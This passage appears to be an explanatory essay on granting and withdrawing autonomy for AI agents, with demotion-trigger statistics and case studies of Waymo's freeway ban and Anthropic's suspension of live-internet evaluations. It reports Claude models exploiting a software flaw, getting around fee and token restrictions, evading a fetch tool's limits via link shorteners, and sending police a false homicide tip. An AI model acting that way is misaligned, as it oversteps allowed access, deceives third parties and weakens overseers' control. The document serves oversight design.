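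- The rate is lower than it was three measurement periods earlier.
- The rate is below a set limit.
- Enough outputs pass an automatic quality check, if the organization has a validated one.
- A person authorizes the promotion.

Demotion happens automatically, without authorization, if the correction rate rises above a second limit or the agent's inputs become too unlike those it has handled before. To regain the level, the agent must meet all the promotion conditions again and get a new authorization.

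Separate levels for each skill suit the coding agent, which may be reliable with wording but poor at page layout. But they leave less evidence for each level. If the company divides the agent's work into three equally common skills, the agent takes three times as long to complete the 299 changes per skill that the zero-failure rule requires for a 1% limit.

An agent that needed no corrections three periods ago cannot meet the requirement to improve, however good its work is, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero, while an agent recovering from a bad spell passes easily. The company would do better to require a low rate over several periods instead of an improvement.

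Once the agent acts alone, engineers may read only a tenth of its changes. If they would correct 5% of the changes when reading them all, they will then correct only 0.5%. The demotion rule should therefore use the correction rate among changes that someone read. Even that rate can be misleadingly low if reviewers have stopped reading carefully, so Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting faulty outputs.

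The pilot did not test the promotion and demotion rules. One AI model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another graded the answers on six qualities. When the prompts moved to an unfamiliar topic, the average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step was 0.770. Switching to another way of producing answers raised that score to 0.905. The pilot had no human grades or significance tests, so it is weak evidence that the switch works, but the low next-step score is still a good reason not to monitor only the average.

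Demotion also has to stop actions that are already under way. In Shajari's example, an agent queues a trading order with valid permission, and new evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit. A system that treats the order as already approved would still send it. In Shajari's design, each order carries the version number of the authority behind it, and a checkpoint rejects the order if that version is out of date. The coding company's release system should likewise check the agent's current level when a change goes live, in case the agent lost its permission while the change was waiting.

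Shajari tested this check in simulated trading, along with how agents lose and regain authority. The tests show that the software follows its rules in one setting, but not that the rules prevent harm. Khan and K S also propose automatic demotion, for example when a new model starts finishing more edits without checking them. They have built the recording system but not the part that would enforce a demotion. A company adopting any of these designs should treat its first year as a trial.

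The organization should also add a waiting period after each demotion, perhaps four weeks, so that an agent near the limit doesn't keep moving up and down. During that time someone has to find the cause and write a test for it. The cause may not be the agent, since Weber and Taneja point out that an organization's methods or grading standards can change. A stricter reviewer would raise the error count even if the agent's work had stayed the same.

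### A trigger for demotion

Suppose the company accepted a 0.1% rate of serious errors that it can reverse, such as a sign-up page that will not load. At 500 changes a week, the agent makes 2,000 changes in four weeks, with two such errors on average. Some periods will have more by chance. If the errors are independent and λ is the average number, the chance of five or more is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24)

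With λ = 2, the chance of demoting an agent that is no worse than the company agreed to accept is about 5%. If the error rate rises to 0.5%, λ becomes 10 and the chance of demotion is about 97%.

| Errors in four weeks that trigger demotion | False alarm in one period | At least one false alarm in a year | Catches a rise to 0.2% | Catches a rise to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 87% | 57% | 99% |
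| 5 | 5% | 50% | 37% | 97% |
| 6 | 2% | 20% | 21% | 93% |

Five is a reasonable choice if each error takes about 40 hours to fix. Returning to human approval adds 450 reviews a week, which take 90 hours. At a 0.1% error rate, repairs take 20 hours a week, so demotion wastes time. At 0.5%, they take 100 hours, so demotion is worthwhile if reviewers catch more than 90% of the errors. At 0.2%, repairs take only 40 hours, so the company loses little by missing most rises to that rate.

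The calculation assumes that the company finds every serious error within the four weeks. If it finds only half, the chance of catching a rise to 0.5% falls from 97% to 56%. Lowering the trigger to three raises that chance to 88%, with an 8% chance of a false alarm. If the company relies entirely on the 10% sample, a trigger of five catches the rise less than 1% of the time. A demotion rule can therefore look strict in a policy but almost never take effect. The company needs customer complaints and automatic page checks as well as the sample, and should plant faults to estimate what share of errors the three methods find together.

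The right trigger also depends on volume. When the agent released only 200 changes a week, four weeks of releases would have contained 0.8 errors on average. A trigger of three errors would then have given about the same false alarm rate, but would have caught a rise in the error rate to 0.5% only 76% of the time.

One critical failure should trigger an immediate review. Even if the agent makes such an error only once in 10,000 changes, the company will hold two or three of these reviews a year. They are worth the effort because the gate probably could not test enough changes to show that critical failures were so rare. The agent should stop releasing that kind of change until the head of engineering has seen the cause. If the review finds a fault in one template, the rest of the agent's work can continue.

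### Waymo on California's freeways

In November 2026, California withdrew only part of a driverless system's autonomy. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a person behind the wheel, testing without one, and deployment, which allows public use. On 11 November, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways by restricting the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

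Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the incidents that led to the order. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety."

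Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets without a driver and test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. This restriction is a good model for a demotion because it removed autonomy where the failures had occurred and left a way to gather evidence for restoring it. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. That was sensible because a weakness in handling road closures would probably also affect its cars in other states.

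Waymo claims to have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones. It also said nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident and that the episodes were "largely isolated." If the same advantage holds on freeways and passengers switch to cars with human drivers, the ban could lead to more injuries.

But an average over all driving reveals little about an uncommon situation. A system that works perfectly 98% of the time and fails half the time in the remaining 2% has an overall failure rate of only 1%. If that 2% is driving near road closures, the system is still dangerous to the workers inside them. The DMV also had evidence that the incidents were not isolated. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May over problems in construction zones, and a federal recall report in June described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. The problem recurred after Waymo resumed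 the rides later in the year.

The first return to freeways therefore came too early, or after the wrong tests. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has set no date for lifting the ban. The company should likewise test the coding agent on new cases of the condition that caused its demotion before restoring a permission, because a month of ordinary work without errors might include no such case.

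### Anthropic's evaluations on the live internet

Anthropic withdrew a permission more broadly in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact."

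On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It used a Philadelphia police form to send a message claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions." The tip was marked as spam, and nobody passed it to investigators.

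Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these." A general suspension was reasonable because the failures had several causes. Blocking forms alone would not have stopped models from exploiting software flaws or getting around fees. However, tests without the live internet are less like real use.

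Anthropic's condition for restoring access is weaker than California's in one respect, because Anthropic decides for itself whether its monitoring is good enough, whereas Waymo has to convince the DMV. Anthropic's condition also concerns detection, and a monitor could detect every false tip too late to stop it. The condition should therefore require the monitor to block the action before it reaches the website.

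The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable." CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, so the full delay was longer than two months. Better monitoring would detect failures sooner, but reporting them needs its own deadline. The coding company could require engineers to tell affected customers within two working days of finding a critical failure, even if they do not yet know the cause.

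### What makes demotion hard

A company can't demote an agent for errors the company hasn't found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more serious example than the false tip. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and found three. In August, while preparing material for METR, it came across transcripts that the search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

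Anthropic could look back seven months because it had kept the transcripts. A company that stores only recent history could not. In the coding sessions that Khan and K S studied, 48.1% of the log data would have fallen outside a limit of two mebibytes (about two million bytes) per session. Keeping everything is also risky, because records in 16 of the 45 sessions contained what looked like passwords or access keys. A company should remove these before storing its logs.

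Real-time monitoring is better still. According to Fortune, OpenAI has introduced tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. The automatic pause is useful because an alert at night may reach nobody. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The monitor looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. Haiku was supposed to be on the web and filled in an ordinary form, so this monitor would probably have missed the false tip.

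A company that depends on an agent's autonomy may also be reluctant to withdraw it. At level 3 the coding company spends about ten hours a week on review, and a demotion would raise that to 100. If the engineers have moved to other projects, managers will be tempted to explain the errors away. When the count stands at four, the team may insist that the next broken page was minor. Someone outside the team should therefore classify the errors, and the permission system should carry out the demotion without waiting for a meeting.

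The company can also reduce the burden of demotion. If all five errors involved images, and 120 of the 500 weekly changes involve images, returning only image changes to human approval adds about 22 hours of review a week. The company can also decide in advance which changes may wait. With 40 hours available, engineers can review 200 changes a week and leave the less urgent ones in the queue.

People may also lose the skill they need to take the work back. When six engineers reviewed every change, each read about 83 a week. At level 3 each reads about eight, and an engineer who joined after the agent's promotion may never have reviewed a full day's worth of changes. If the agent were demoted, engineers who were out of practice would review more slowly, so the extra work would exceed the estimated 90 hours, and they might miss the faults that human approval is supposed to catch.

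Once a quarter, the company could return one kind of change to level 1 for a week without warning the reviewers, and plant a few faults among the drafts. The exercise would take some of the hours the agent saves, but it would give engineers practice and show the head of engineering how long reviews now take, how many faults people catch, and whether the permission system stops the agent from releasing changes.
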